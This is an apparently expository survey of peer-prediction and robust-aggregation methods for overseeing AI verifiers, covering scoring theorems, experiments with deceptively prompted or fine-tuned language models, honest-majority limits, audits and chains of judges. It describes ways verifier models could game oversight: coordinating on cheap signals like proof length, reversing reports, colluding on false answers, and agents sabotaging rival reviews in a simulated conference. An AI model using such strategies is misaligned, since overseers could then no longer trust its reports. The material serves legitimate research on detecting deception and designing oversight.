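Kong and Schoenebeck prove that no scoring rule can always give reversed reports a strictly lower score than honest ones unless the overseer knows something about the prior. Their argument compares a pool in which 90% of proofs are correct with one in which 10% are. Reversed reports on the first pool have the same frequencies as honest reports on the second, and vice versa. If honesty always scored higher than reversal, honest reports on the first pool would have to score both higher and lower than honest reports on the second, which is impossible.

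They reply that reversing reports is unnatural and risky, and takes as much work as reporting honestly. This is a good answer if verifiers care only about pay, and a few proofs with known answers would usually expose the reversal. The answer is weaker if verifiers want wrong proofs accepted, because they lose nothing by reversing their reports once all of them do it.

### When honest opinions are wrong

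Peer prediction rewards verifiers for reporting their signals honestly, even when those signals are wrong. If all the verifiers fail to notice when a proof invalidly swaps a limit and an integral, they will honestly pass that proof and their scores won't suffer. Shared errors can even raise their scores. Two identical copies of a verifier that is right 80% of the time always agree on the same proof, so they score $1-0.5=0.5$, compared with 0.18 for two equally accurate verifiers with independent errors.

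A verifier that is more accurate than its peers can get a lower score by reporting honestly. Suppose that of 100 proofs, 50 are correct, 40 have obvious errors and 10 have a subtle error. Verifier A judges every proof correctly, but verifier B passes the ten with the subtle error. If A reports honestly, the two agree on 90% of shared proofs and 50% of unrelated ones, and A scores the difference, 0.40. If A also passes the ten proofs it knows to be wrong, the rates are 100% and 52%, and it scores 0.48.

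This doesn't contradict the theorems, because they assume A's report can express its whole signal. Here A has three signals (correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong) but only two possible reports, so it has to merge two of them. The merger that best predicts B is the false one. Giving A a third report would remove the penalty under a mutual information rule. But the overseer would have to know this distinction mattered, and a more capable verifier may notice many things for which nobody has provided a report.

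### Coordination on a cheap signal

Gao and colleagues object that verifiers usually have more than one signal. A student grading an essay can see its length and formatting at a glance, but judging its argument takes much longer. In their model, each verifier can either spend effort to get a high-quality signal or use one that takes no effort and is unrelated to quality but identical for everyone.

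Suppose half of the proofs are longer than 30 pages, and A and B pass exactly those. They agree on every shared proof and on half of the unrelated ones, so they earn 0.5 without reading anything. This is nearly three times what honest readers earn, and no pass-or-fail strategy can earn more. Scoring by mutual information doesn't help, because A can predict B's report exactly from the length of the proof.

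The Bayesian Truth Serum gives a score of 0 if all verifiers base their reports on the same unambiguous feature, because everyone then forecasts the result perfectly. But verifiers can still score higher by reporting on a slightly ambiguous feature than by reporting on correctness. For example, if half of the proofs are well presented and each verifier recognises this 90% of the time, reporting on presentation gets an information score of 0.146, compared with 0.126 for correctness.

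Gao and colleagues study scoring rules that use only the verifiers' reports and require no knowledge of how the signals are distributed. They prove that for every such rule, there are settings where all the verifiers are better off in another equilibrium than in the one where they honestly report the intended signal, because the rule cannot identify which signal the overseer wanted.

Knowing the distribution would not solve this either. Suppose the overseer knows that honest verifiers agree on 68% of proofs and refuses to pay for more agreement than that. The verifiers can judge each proof by its length, then each independently reverse 20% of their reports. Their reports then have the same joint frequencies as honest ones, so any rule based only on the reports must pay them the same as honest verifiers, even though they did not read the proofs.

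This is consistent with the theorem that honesty is a dominant strategy, because that theorem covers only strategies that transform the intended signal. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) states this limit when it applies the information argument to AI evaluation. Its guarantee excludes shared randomness, and it warns that verifiers can also add unhelpful overlap.

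Shnayder and colleagues answer the objection with a condition under which verifiers can't score higher by reporting a signal that takes less effort to observe. The intended signal must be more strongly correlated between verifiers, and vary enough from task to task, to earn a higher score than any alternative. If verifiers are right 80% of the time, reporting an unambiguous feature that takes no effort to check scores higher than honest reporting when the feature is present in between 10% and 90% of the proofs. With 95% accuracy, the range narrows to between about 28% and 72%. More accurate verifiers therefore help, but reporting a feature present in half the proofs still scores higher than honest reporting unless the verifiers are perfect.

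Another reply is that the verifiers have to coordinate. If A switches to judging by length while B still reads the proofs, A's score falls from 0.18 to 0, so honesty is still an equilibrium. People who can't communicate may not settle on the same feature. This is less reassuring for copies of one model, which are likely to notice the same features. It is also less reassuring for models trained together on this score, since training could lead them to the higher-scoring strategy without explicit agreement. Gao and colleagues recommend adding some trusted evaluators and rewarding verifiers for agreeing with them instead of with each other.

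## Does peer prediction work on language models?

Language models rarely give answers as short as "pass" or "fail". Two models can solve a problem correctly in different words, so counting exact matches between their answers would show almost no agreement. Qiu and colleagues instead use a third model to measure how much one answer helps predict another.

### Scoring an answer by what it helps to predict

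The source is the model whose answer receives the score. The target is another model that answered the same question. The expert is a language model that predicts the target's answer twice, once from the question alone and once after also reading the source's answer. The source earns the gain in log-probability:

$$\text{score}=\log P(\text{target's answer}\mid\text{source's answer})-\log P(\text{target's answer}).$$

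Every participant is paired with every other, once as source and once as target. The expert is a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the researchers can get the probability of a long answer without asking the expert to state it. They feed the expert the target's exact answer and add up the log-probabilities. They also show it three earlier questions with both participants' answers, so it can learn how the two tend to respond.

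Verifiers A and B come from the balanced pool, where half of the proofs are correct and each verifier is right 80% of the time. Without A's report, the expert gives B a 50% chance of passing a proof. If A passes it, the forecast rises to 68%. A then scores $\ln(0.68/0.5)\approx0.31$ if B also passes the proof and $\ln(0.32/0.5)\approx-0.45$ if B fails it. An honest A averages 0.066. If B stays honest but A passes every proof, A averages $-0.069$. If A instead reverses every report, it averages $-0.205$.

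In their slides for ICLR 2026, where the work appeared, Qiu and colleagues use a puzzle to explain why this could favour better-informed models. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? The answer is 4, but most people say 3. Someone who knows the answer is 4 can guess that others will say 3, but someone who believes it is 3 has no reason to predict that others will say 4. A well-informed source can therefore, in principle, help the expert predict even a wrong answer, provided the expert knows that people who say 4 tend to have peers who say 3.

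### The two theorems

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior. Honest reporting by everyone is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average payment. An honest source's average payment is the mutual information between its answer and the target's, so the proof can follow Kong and Schoenebeck's argument.

In the theory, the experts also receive payments, equal to the sum of the two log-probabilities they gave to the target's answer, which rewards accurate forecasts. The theorem states that every agent receives its highest payment under honesty, but the proof covers only the participants, and the claim is false for the experts. In the balanced pool, an expert averages about $-1.32$ when A and B are honest. If both always pass, the expert forecasts every report with certainty and earns 0, the highest possible payment.

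Grant Schoenebeck and Fang-Yi Yu's original rule multiplied the second term of the source's reward by 3, which made the source's and expert's rewards add up to twice the gain in log-probability. That total favours informative reports. Qiu and colleagues drop the 3 to get a more stable evaluation score, which does no harm while the expert is a fixed model. But if developers trained one model in all the roles on the sum of the rewards, it would maximise that sum by making its reports predictable.

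The second theorem allows different priors, provided that they all come from the same distribution and do not differ without limit. Honesty is then approximately incentive compatible: with probability at least $1-\delta$, no participant can raise its average payment by more than $\epsilon$ by changing its strategy alone. The number of participants and the number of experts must each be at least

$$16K\log\left(K+|\mathcal A|/\delta\right),\qquad\text{where }K=(I_0+L_0)/\epsilon.$$

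Here $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of possible answers, $I_0$ limits how strongly any two answers can be related, and $L_0$ limits how far two priors can disagree about an answer's probability. If $I_0+L_0=2$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, a question with four possible answers requires nearly 1,500 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, the formula gives 1.6 million of each. The true requirement may be higher, because the theorem has $\epsilon$ where a step in its proof has $\epsilon^2$, the usual rate for the inequality used in that step.

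Smaller pools may still work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the main experiments used a handful of participants and usually one expert, so the second theorem does not explain their results. The theorem also doesn't show that the honest equilibrium yields a higher reward than other equilibria, as the first theorem does for participants.

### Retraining a deceptive model

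To test the score as a training reward, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then tried to restore its accuracy without using correct answers.

The full set had 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, law and medicine. Four copies of the original model answered questions, one of which was instructed to deceive. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has only 0.135 billion parameters. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each question formed a pair, and the damaged model was trained on 120,000 such pairs to prefer the higher-scoring answer.

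The retrained model recovered most of the lost accuracy. In a comparison run, a judge model graded each answer directly, and those grades determined the pairs. Retraining on those pairs recovered less accuracy, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the expert.

This is good evidence that the score can identify better answers with very little help from the expert. Qiu and colleagues also take it to suggest that the score withstands optimisation pressure, but the experiment applied little. The pairs were fixed in advance, so the model never received scores for its own new answers and could not discover answers that score well without being true. Three of the four participants were also honest, so most of the preferred answers had to come from them.

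### Weak experts and strong participants

The theorems cover participants that respond to the score, either because developers trained them on it or because they reason about how to maximise it. Ordinary models have not been trained on the score and do not reason about how to maximise it. Qiu and colleagues note that training models on the score changes them little, and take this as a reason to expect that the score can also evaluate models that have not been trained on it.

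The experiment compared Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using a 7-billion-parameter expert. Larger models generally scored higher across the 85 domains. The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy in a domain was 0.50 overall and about 0.8 in mathematics and biology. It was 0.02 in the humanities and $-0.56$ in general knowledge, meaning that less accurate results in general knowledge tended to get higher scores.

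For single answers, the correlation with correctness was much weaker. In a test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, it peaked at 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and fell to $-0.04$ with a 3-billion-parameter expert and $-0.16$ with a 7-billion-parameter one. A direct judge of 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues attribute the low values to comparing a continuous score with a yes-or-no outcome. That can't explain the negative correlations or most of the weakness, because scores that follow a bell curve and perfectly separate the correct half of the answers from the wrong half would still have a correlation of about 0.8.

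To test peer prediction against deception, they gave copies of one model either an honest prompt or a prompt to write false but convincing answers, then measured how well the scores distinguished honest copies from deceptive ones. Surprisingly, peer prediction got better at this as the participants became larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times larger. Direct judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

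Their explanation is that a capable expert can work out most of the target's answer alone, so the source's answer changes its forecast little. A weak expert depends more on the source, so it gains more from an honest answer and loses more from a misleading one.

The trend is less regular in a separate test with one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the honest copy scored higher; chance would give 50%.

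| Expert | SmolLM-360M participants | Qwen2.5-1.5B participants | Qwen2.5-3B participants | Qwen2.5-7B participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 54.1 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 66.5 | 74.3 | 76.2 | 80.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.0 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 62.4 | 54.2 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.7 | 80.6 | 74.6 | 74.1 |

The smaller experts did better with larger participants, as the explanation predicts. But the highest figure came from the 7B expert with participants about a fifth of its size, and the 3B expert favoured the deceptive copy of the 7B model. Size alone is a poor guide to choosing an expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several on questions with known answers, which still requires some ground truth.

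Honest answers might score well only because they resemble each other. To check this, Qiu and colleagues mixed models from different families and, separately, used equal numbers of honest and deceptive participants. The trend with size persisted in both tests. It also appeared with MisleadLM, a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human approval. Its learned deception is more realistic than deception produced by a prompt to lie, but it was not trained to get a high peer prediction score.

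### When most participants lie

The theorems guarantee only that no participant gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. In the appendix, Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive participants among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceptive participant scored lower than the honest ones. When two or three were deceptive, they scored higher than the honest ones, so the method rewarded wrong answers.

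Deceptive participants had less effect on a much smaller expert, SmolLM-360M. Its scores still favoured the honest participants when half were deceptive, and were mixed when three were. In a further test, one participant changed its answer while the others kept theirs. With this expert, honest answers scored higher overall for every mix of participants.

Each deceptive copy followed its own prompt, so the test shows what happens when liars are common, not when they coordinate. Coordination could be worse, since the liars could agree on one false answer and make it easy to predict. Qiu and colleagues propose large and diverse pools as a remedy, but the presenter of the slides called this more of a heuristic than a robust solution.

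He had the same reservation about information that only one participant has. If A finds a subtle gap that B and the expert don't know about, mentioning it doesn't help predict B's answer, so A gets no reward for it. A larger pool makes it harder for A to be sure that nobody else noticed the gap. But if one model is far more capable than all the others, it will often be the only one to notice.

### Asking whether two answers have the same source

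Robertson and Koyejo also score information, but they don't need a model's word probabilities. They show a language model two responses and ask whether these come from the same source, such as the same news article. Half of the sum of absolute differences described earlier, called the total variation distance, measures how well anyone could tell matching pairs from shuffled ones. The score is a lower bound on this distance:

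$$P(\text{"same"}\mid\text{same source})-P(\text{"same"}\mid\text{different sources}).$$

If the overseer model answers "same" for 85% of matching pairs and 20% of shuffled pairs, the score is the difference, 0.65. If it always answers "same", the score is 0. Robertson and Koyejo also treat the overseer as a player and reward it with the sum of the participants' scores. It can't inflate that sum by exaggerating, because whoever shuffled the pairs knows which ones match. Its reward is highest when it distinguishes matching pairs from shuffled ones as well as it can.

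Among strategies that only transform a participant's own signal, honesty is dominant. Participants can also make the overseer's estimate unreliable by changing how often different responses occur. A further theorem addresses this case and limits how much information anyone can certify from $N$ pairs without knowing the distribution of responses. For Shannon's measure, with 100 pairs and a 5% allowance for unlucky samples (on top of the estimator's own error rate), the limit is about 18.6 bits. Raising it by one bit takes about 1.4 times as many pairs, and raising it by ten bits takes 32 times as many. For total variation, which can never exceed 1, the limit with the same 100 pairs is already above 0.99999.

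This is a reason to prefer total variation, but it doesn't prove that the overseer will estimate total variation well. The theorem covers estimators that use only how often each pair of responses recurs, whereas a language model reads their content.

The experiments used ten datasets covering translation, summarisation and scientific peer review. GPT-4o-mini wrote responses under about 30 sets of instructions per dataset, some faithful and others manipulative or lazy. It also served as both the overseer and a conventional judge. The test was how often a pair of faithful responses scored above a pair containing a manipulative or lazy one. With the information score, they did so 70–77% of the time in translation and summarisation but only 54% in peer review, close to the 50% expected by chance. Over all ten datasets, the information score averaged 73% and the judge 66%, although the judge had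 access to the source text.

They then tampered with the responses to one summarisation dataset in four ways, including changing the case of letters and inserting tags. The information score fell from 77% to between 71% and 76%. The judge scored between 54% and 67% with the source text and stayed near chance without it.

However, all four attacks raised the average information score. Two of them inserted tags derived from the context, which can make responses overlap without preserving any content. The guarantee does not cover such overlap, and Robertson and Koyejo did not test participants that optimise for it. They also found that a judge with the source text separated good from bad responses better than their score did when Llama-3.3-70B was used for both.

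Shared information can also be a poor proxy for accuracy. News summaries with invented hints of conspiracy scored 0.62, compared with 0.64 for summaries written by people. Peer reviews that misreported a paper's results scored 0.89, compared with 0.90 for faithful reviews. A false review can be easy to match with another review of the same paper because it mentions so many of the paper's details. Robertson and Koyejo therefore recommend using the score alongside other checks rather than ranking responses by the score alone.

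### Later uses

Models not told to deceive can often grade each other reasonably well without any special scoring rule. In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, grade one another's answers. The average grades correlated with accuracy at 0.90 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and at 0.87 on grade-school mathematics. Margalit and colleagues note that familiarity with these public benchmarks may have helped. The models had nothing to gain from a good grade, so the results are evidence of how well they can grade, not of how incentives affect their grading.

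Incentives matter more when the participants are outside parties. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang et al., 2026) uses peer prediction to decide which documents a summary should rely on. The method splits a draft into claims, determines each document's position on every claim, and filters out documents with low scores. The publishers of these documents may well behave like the strategic agents in the theorems, because they stand to gain exposure.

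*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar gain in log-probability to train three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models answer a question in turn, and the last answer, written after reading the others, serves as the reference. Training raised average accuracy by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three mathematics benchmarks. But the method doesn't reward informative answers, because each model trains on its own answer, and the more that answer helps to predict the reference, the smaller the update. The improvement in accuracy therefore doesn't show that rewarding models for informative reports makes them more honest.

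### Does training lead to the honest equilibrium?

Even if honesty is an equilibrium, training may not reach it. Training adjusts a model based on the scores of its past answers, and the other models may be changing at the same time.

Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, studied this problem for two agents with pass-or-fail signals. On each task, an agent can report its signal, report the opposite, or report pass or fail regardless of its signal. Learning algorithms are commonly required to have no regret, meaning that in the long run they do about as well on average as the best single strategy would have done in hindsight. They prove that for any scoring rule that uses a fixed number of recent reports, some no-regret algorithms never settle on honesty. Their example is a pair of agents that follow a prearranged sequence of passes and fails whatever their signals.

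*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) applies online learning to a group of language models without retraining them, and includes a no-regret guarantee. Such a guarantee implies honesty only under further conditions. Even then, honest reports are optimal here only up to a consistent relabelling, such as swapping "pass" and "fail".

Feng, Yu and Chen also have a positive result for agents that choose among the four strategies according to the total reward each strategy would have earned. If both agents eventually favour the best strategy strongly enough, the Correlated Agreement mechanism leads them either to honesty or to reversing every report. Once honesty has earned more for both agents, each uses it more often, which increases the other's reward for honesty.

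This supports peer prediction as a training method, but language models are a much harder case. They have far more than four strategies, including judging a proof by its length, and training samples only some of them. Training also makes a model more likely to produce whatever scored well, including answers that exploit the expert's weaknesses. The model doesn't calculate the best response to the other models' strategies, so it may not behave like the rational agent in the theorems. The experiments of Qiu and colleagues don't show that it does, because the deception in them came from prompts or earlier training and no model adapted to the score over many rounds.

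A direct test would train several models on fresh peer prediction scores for many rounds and use hidden correct answers to check whether accuracy rises with the reward. Some groups should start with mostly deceptive models, because the 7-billion-parameter expert gave higher scores to deceptive answers once half of the participants were lying. Reinforcing the highest-scoring answers in such a group could strengthen the deception.

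## What survives when some verifiers lie arbitrarily or together?

Peer prediction can influence only verifiers that have an incentive to score well. Some may have a stronger incentive to get a wrong proof accepted, and several may coordinate to do it. The overseer can then assume only that at least a share $\alpha$ of the verifiers is honest. It doesn't know which ones, and the rest may report anything.

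### Two worlds with the same reports

Suppose ten verifiers judge a proof, and five of them are honest and never make mistakes. Verifiers 1 to 5 pass the proof and verifiers 6 to 10 fail it. Either the proof is correct and verifiers 6 to 10 are lying, or it is wrong and verifiers 1 to 5 are lying. The reports are identical in both cases, so a rule that uses only the reports must give the same verdict in both, and that verdict is wrong in one of them. A rule that accepts with probability $x$ is wrong with probability $1-x$ in the first case and $x$ in the second, so randomising cannot bring the chance of error below 50% in both.

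When half of the verifiers lie, judging more proofs doesn't help, because the liars can report the opposite of what they believe on every proof. If honest verifiers sometimes make mistakes, the liars can add random errors to look equally error-prone. Adding more verifiers doesn't help either if half of the new ones lie.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) describe the same symmetry for numerical data in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. If half of the data points are fake, they can have the same distribution as the real ones except for a shifted average, and nothing in the data shows which average is right. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) point out in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* that when fewer than half of the raters are honest, the liars can behave exactly like honest raters who have shuffled the items, instead of reversing their ratings. For example, they can give proof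 7 the ratings that proof 3 deserves.

### What an honest majority restores

If more than half of the verifiers are honest and never wrong, the majority verdict is always right. If honest verifiers sometimes make mistakes, more of them are needed. Suppose 60 of 100 verifiers are honest, and each of those 60 is right 80% of the time. About 12 of them will pass a wrong proof by mistake. If the 40 liars also pass it, it gets about 52 votes, so the majority usually accepts it. For the majority of a large group to be reliably right, the honest share times the honest verifiers' accuracy must exceed one half. That product is 0.48 in this example and would be 0.56 with 70 honest verifiers.

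With many proofs, an overseer can also try to identify the liars from their reports and ignore them. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) does this under fairly strict conditions. Honest verifiers must fit the Dawid–Skene model and be better than chance, and there must be at least five of them if reports are pass or fail. The liars must not see the honest verifiers' reports. They must also deviate from the model, which liars who reverse every verdict don't do.

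For numerical scores, an honest majority limits the damage but doesn't remove it. Suppose six honest verifiers score a proof 60, 64, 68, 72, 76 and 80, so that their average and median are both 70. If four liars each score it 0, the average drops to 42, but the median only drops to 62. If the liars give 100 instead, the median rises to 78. The liars can therefore move the median by about 8 points in either direction, and adding more verifiers in the same proportions doesn't reduce this. Charikar and colleagues prove a similar guarantee for averages in any number of dimensions. When the honest fraction $\alpha$ is more than $\tfrac12$, the error is at most a constant times $\sigma$, a bound on the spread of the honest data.

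An honest majority doesn't correct mistakes that the honest verifiers share. The verifiers' reports also can't confirm that a majority is honest. If all the verifiers are copies of one model, they may well be all honest or all dishonest, so assuming an honest majority amounts to assuming that the model is honest.

### Checking a few items when most raters lie

The overseer can find out which of the two camps of five is honest by working through one proof itself, provided the camps disagree on that proof. It can then trust the honest camp on every other proof. Steinhardt and colleagues show that a similar approach works when most raters lie, the honest ones make mistakes, and each rater sees only some of the items.

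In this model, $n$ raters score $m$ items from 0 to 1, and each rater receives about $k$ random items. At least $\alpha n$ raters are reliable, meaning their errors are independent and their ratings match the manager's on average. The others may collude, know how the reliable raters behave, and rate some items accurately to gain credibility. The manager rates about $k_0$ random items and wants to find the best $\beta m$ items, such as the best half of the submitted proofs.

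For equal numbers of raters and items, the manager can, with probability 99%, select $\beta m$ items whose average quality is at most $\epsilon$ below that of the true best ones, using

$$k=O\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4}\right),\qquad k_0=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon^2}\right).$$

The $O$ hides constant factors, and the $\tilde O$ also hides logarithms. Neither bound grows with the number of items, so a manager needs no more checks for a million proofs than for ten thousand.

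The raters must do far more work than the manager. With $\alpha=0.4$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, and ignoring the hidden factors, the manager must make 200 checks, while each rater must provide 312,500 ratings. Steinhardt and colleagues show that the manager's number is close to the minimum when $\alpha\le\beta$, but they expect that the raters' number can be reduced. The formula they hope for would require about 230 ratings from each rater in this example. For now, the theorem shows that a small amount of trusted work can be enough, but it doesn't provide a practical method.

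Many crowdsourcing projects test their raters by mixing in questions with known answers, called a gold set. Steinhardt and colleagues avoid gold sets because liars may recognise the questions. Their manager instead checks items chosen at random after all the ratings are in, so liars can't prepare for the checks.

### Why the method works

The reliable raters form a group of at least $\alpha n$ who roughly agree on which items are best. At most $1/\alpha$ separate groups of that size can exist, which means at most two if $\alpha=0.4$. The manager compares each group's choices with their own ratings of a few random items and keeps the group that matches best. A group of liars can match best only if the items it chooses are nearly as good, so the manager loses little by following it.

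Finding the groups is difficult because two raters will rarely have rated the same item. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore reconstruct every rater's favourites at once. Let $\tilde A_{ij}$ be the rating that rater $i$ gave to item $j$, or 0 if there is none. They look for a table $M$, in which $M_{ij}$ is close to 1 if item $j$ belongs among rater $i$'s favourites, by solving

$$\max_M\ \sum_{i,j}\tilde A_{ij}M_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad 0\le M_{ij}\le 1,\quad \sum_j M_{ij}\le\beta m,\quad \|M\|_*\le\frac{2}{\alpha\epsilon}\sqrt{\alpha\beta nm}.$$

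Limiting each rater to $\beta m$ favourites stops a liar from gaining influence by giving top ratings to a random half of the items. Without the limit, if only a tenth of the items were good, this liar would have more influence than an honest rater who praises only that tenth. The nuclear norm $\|M\|_*$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Limiting it keeps down the number of different patterns of opinion in the matrix, so the method fills in a rater's missing opinions from raters who seem to think alike.

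The proof has to show that neither noise nor lies can do much harm. For noise, Steinhardt and colleagues use known results on random matrices to show that the best table for the noisy ratings is almost the best for noise-free ones. The liars can affect the honest raters' rows only through the limit on the nuclear norm, which applies to the whole table. Using Lagrange multipliers, they turn this limit into a penalty that bounds how far the liars can push the honest rows away from the right items. The manager then needs to compare their own ratings with only a small random sample of rows. For $\alpha=0.4$ and a 1% chance of failure, the published version samples about 27 rows.

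The reliable raters can also be harsher or more lenient than the manager, as long as they rank the items in roughly the same order. The published bound on the loss of quality is $(2L+1)\epsilon$, where $L$ is large when a big difference in quality produces only a small difference in average ratings. For pass or fail judgments with accuracy $a$, $L$ is $1/(2a-1)$, so the bound is $3\epsilon$ for perfect raters ($L=1$) and $11\epsilon$ for raters who are right 60% of the time ($L=5$). To keep the same guarantee with the weaker raters, $\epsilon$ must be 3.7 times smaller, so the manager needs about 13 times as many checks and each rater must give about 180 times as many ratings.

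### Make a short list, then choose from it

Charikar and colleagues apply grouping and then checking to a wide range of learning problems. Their intuition is that false data either resemble the honest data, and so can shift the answer only slightly, or differ enough for an algorithm to separate them. In list-decodable learning, an algorithm that can't identify the honest group returns a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be accurate. When the task is to estimate an average, the best answer on the list has an error of at most about $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$, where $\sigma$ measures the spread of the honest data and $\alpha$ is the honest share. The bound therefore doubles when the honest share falls to a quarter of its size.

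In Charikar and colleagues' semi-verified model, the overseer also has a few trusted data points, which it can use to choose from the list. Choosing among $m$ candidates takes a number of trusted points proportional to $\log m$. For example, suppose 20% of verifiers are honest and never wrong, and the liars form four equal groups, each wrong on half of the proofs. Each time the overseer checks a random proof, it has an even chance of exposing a given false group, so after seven checks the chance that any of them survives is at most $4/2^7\approx3\%$. With 1,000 candidates instead of five, 15 checks would give about the same bound.

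Subtler lies are harder to catch. If each false group is wrong about only 5% of the proofs, reaching the same 3% takes 95 checks. But an overseer who follows one of these groups is also wrong about only 5% of the proofs.

The checks select the best answer on the list, but they can't make that answer more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced only low-accuracy lists, so the answers chosen from them were also inaccurate. It aims to produce more accurate lists.

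Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, worked out how small the honest share can be. In their model each evaluator judges $r$ random items, and a good evaluator gets each one wrong independently with probability $p$. The overseer also knows the true values of a fixed number of random items. With enough evaluators, it can recover almost all the other values if

$$\alpha>\frac{1}{(2-2p)^r}.$$

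Suppose two proofs are both correct, with $r=2$ and $p=0$. There are four possible pairs of verdicts. If exactly a quarter of the evaluators are honest, they all report "pass, pass", and the liars can divide themselves equally among the other three pairs. All four pairs are then equally common. The liars could produce this same split whatever the truth was, so the reports contain no information. If 30% are honest, "pass, pass" makes up at least 30% of the reports, so at least one other pair makes up less than 25% and the overseer can rule it out. Doing this for every pair of proofs leaves only a few substantially different possibilities, and the overseer uses the trusted values to identify the right one.

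If each evaluator reviews ten items and honest evaluators make no mistakes, the honest share can be as low as 1 in 1,024. If honest evaluators are wrong 20% of the time, the share must be above about 1 in 110. However, the result requires more than $n^r$ evaluators when each reviews $r$ of the $n$ items. With 1,000 proofs and ten reviewed by each evaluator, that is more than $10^{30}$ evaluators. The result shows where the limit lies, but no overseer could collect that many reports.

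### Spot checks as a deterrent

Checks can also deter lying, as in the earlier example of the client who pays more for a pass. Suppose a verifier gains 1 by passing a wrong proof, and gets $-19$ instead if an audit exposes it. If the overseer audits a share $q$ of the passes, a false pass earns on average

$$(1-q)\times1-q\times19=1-20q,$$

which is 0 at an audit rate of 5%. A smaller penalty requires more audits. If the overseer can only take back the gain, it must audit every pass.

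Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, find the best trade-off for a related problem. People report their own competence on a scale from 0 to 1, such as their score on a home exam, and all of them want a high grade. The overseer chooses a minimum grade $\gamma$ and can't give any grade below $-\xi$. Anyone who reports $\gamma$ or less gets $\gamma$ without an audit. The overseer audits a higher report $t$ with probability

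$$q=\frac{t-\gamma}{t+\xi},$$

and gives the grade $t$ if the report is true and $-\xi$ if it is false. A false report then earns exactly $\gamma$ on average, which everyone can get honestly. With $t=1$, $\gamma=0$ and $\xi=19$, the formula gives the 5% above. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.5 halves the audit rate for a report of 1, but gives everyone whose competence is below 0.5 a grade that is too high.

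Meir and colleagues require a rule to make honesty always a best strategy and never give honest people less than they deserve. They prove that, for any such rule, some choice of $\gamma$ does at least as well on both the number of audits and the accuracy of the grades. The result assumes that audits are always right.

Audit errors weaken the deterrent against lying and penalize honest verifiers. Suppose the auditor of a proof is wrong 10% of the time. At an audit rate of 5%, a false pass now earns 0.10 on average, so verifiers again have an incentive to lie. Raising the rate to about 5.6% removes that incentive, but about one in 180 of an honest verifier's correct passes still brings the penalty of $-19$. A verifier who passes 1,000 correct proofs is almost certain to be penalized at least once, so an overseer who dismisses verifiers after a single failed audit will eventually dismiss the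 honest ones.

Honest mistakes cause the same problem, since an auditor who finds a false pass can't tell whether the verifier lied. Chance matters even more when verifiers report their own accuracy. A verifier that is right 80% of the time will get exactly eight of ten audited proofs right only about 30% of the time, so punishing every mismatch would punish its honest report about 70% of the time. For noisy audits, Meir and colleagues instead use proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score for reporting the true average, even though the result of a single audit may differ from it. They don't claim that these mechanisms are optimal.

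The audit rate needed to deter lying also rises with the liar's gain. Deterring a verifier who gains 100 from a false pass takes an audit rate of 84% with the same penalty. No penalty deters a verifier who cares only about getting a particular wrong proof accepted, and at a 5% audit rate that verifier has a 95% chance of success. *When Reviews Gate Access* (2026) simulates a conference where language-model agents review papers that compete with their own. The rules let them mark down a rival's paper or give an ally's paper the top score, with a 1% chance of being audited and suspended for two rounds. At that audit rate, the loss from a suspension would have to be about 100 times the gain from the dishonest review to remove the incentive.

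### Does another judge help?

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) proves that having a second judge review a verifier's verdict, and a third review the second's, can't recover information that the verifier never received or didn't pass on.

They consider a question about what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded. In one world the study exists and the model reports it correctly. In the other it doesn't exist and the model invents the same answer. If the first judge sees only the text and can't afford to look up the study, it sees the same thing in both worlds. Each later judge sees only what the previous one passed on, so its observation is a function of the one below:

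$$\text{Obs}_{i+1}=f_i(\text{Obs}_i).$$

Two worlds that look the same to the first judge therefore look the same to every later judge, even if the judges give random or probabilistic scores. This again follows from the data processing inequality.

Mason and Anand state two exceptions. The first is when one judge selects answers for a second judge to examine, and the second judge goes back to the original work instead of reading only the first judge's opinion. The other is when a system passes on additional evidence, such as records of what the model retrieved or signed information about its sources. The lemma also assumes that a later judge has no relevant knowledge of its own and lacks the resources for a more demanding check. A second judge who knows the field might recognise at once that Dr. Yamamoto doesn't exist.

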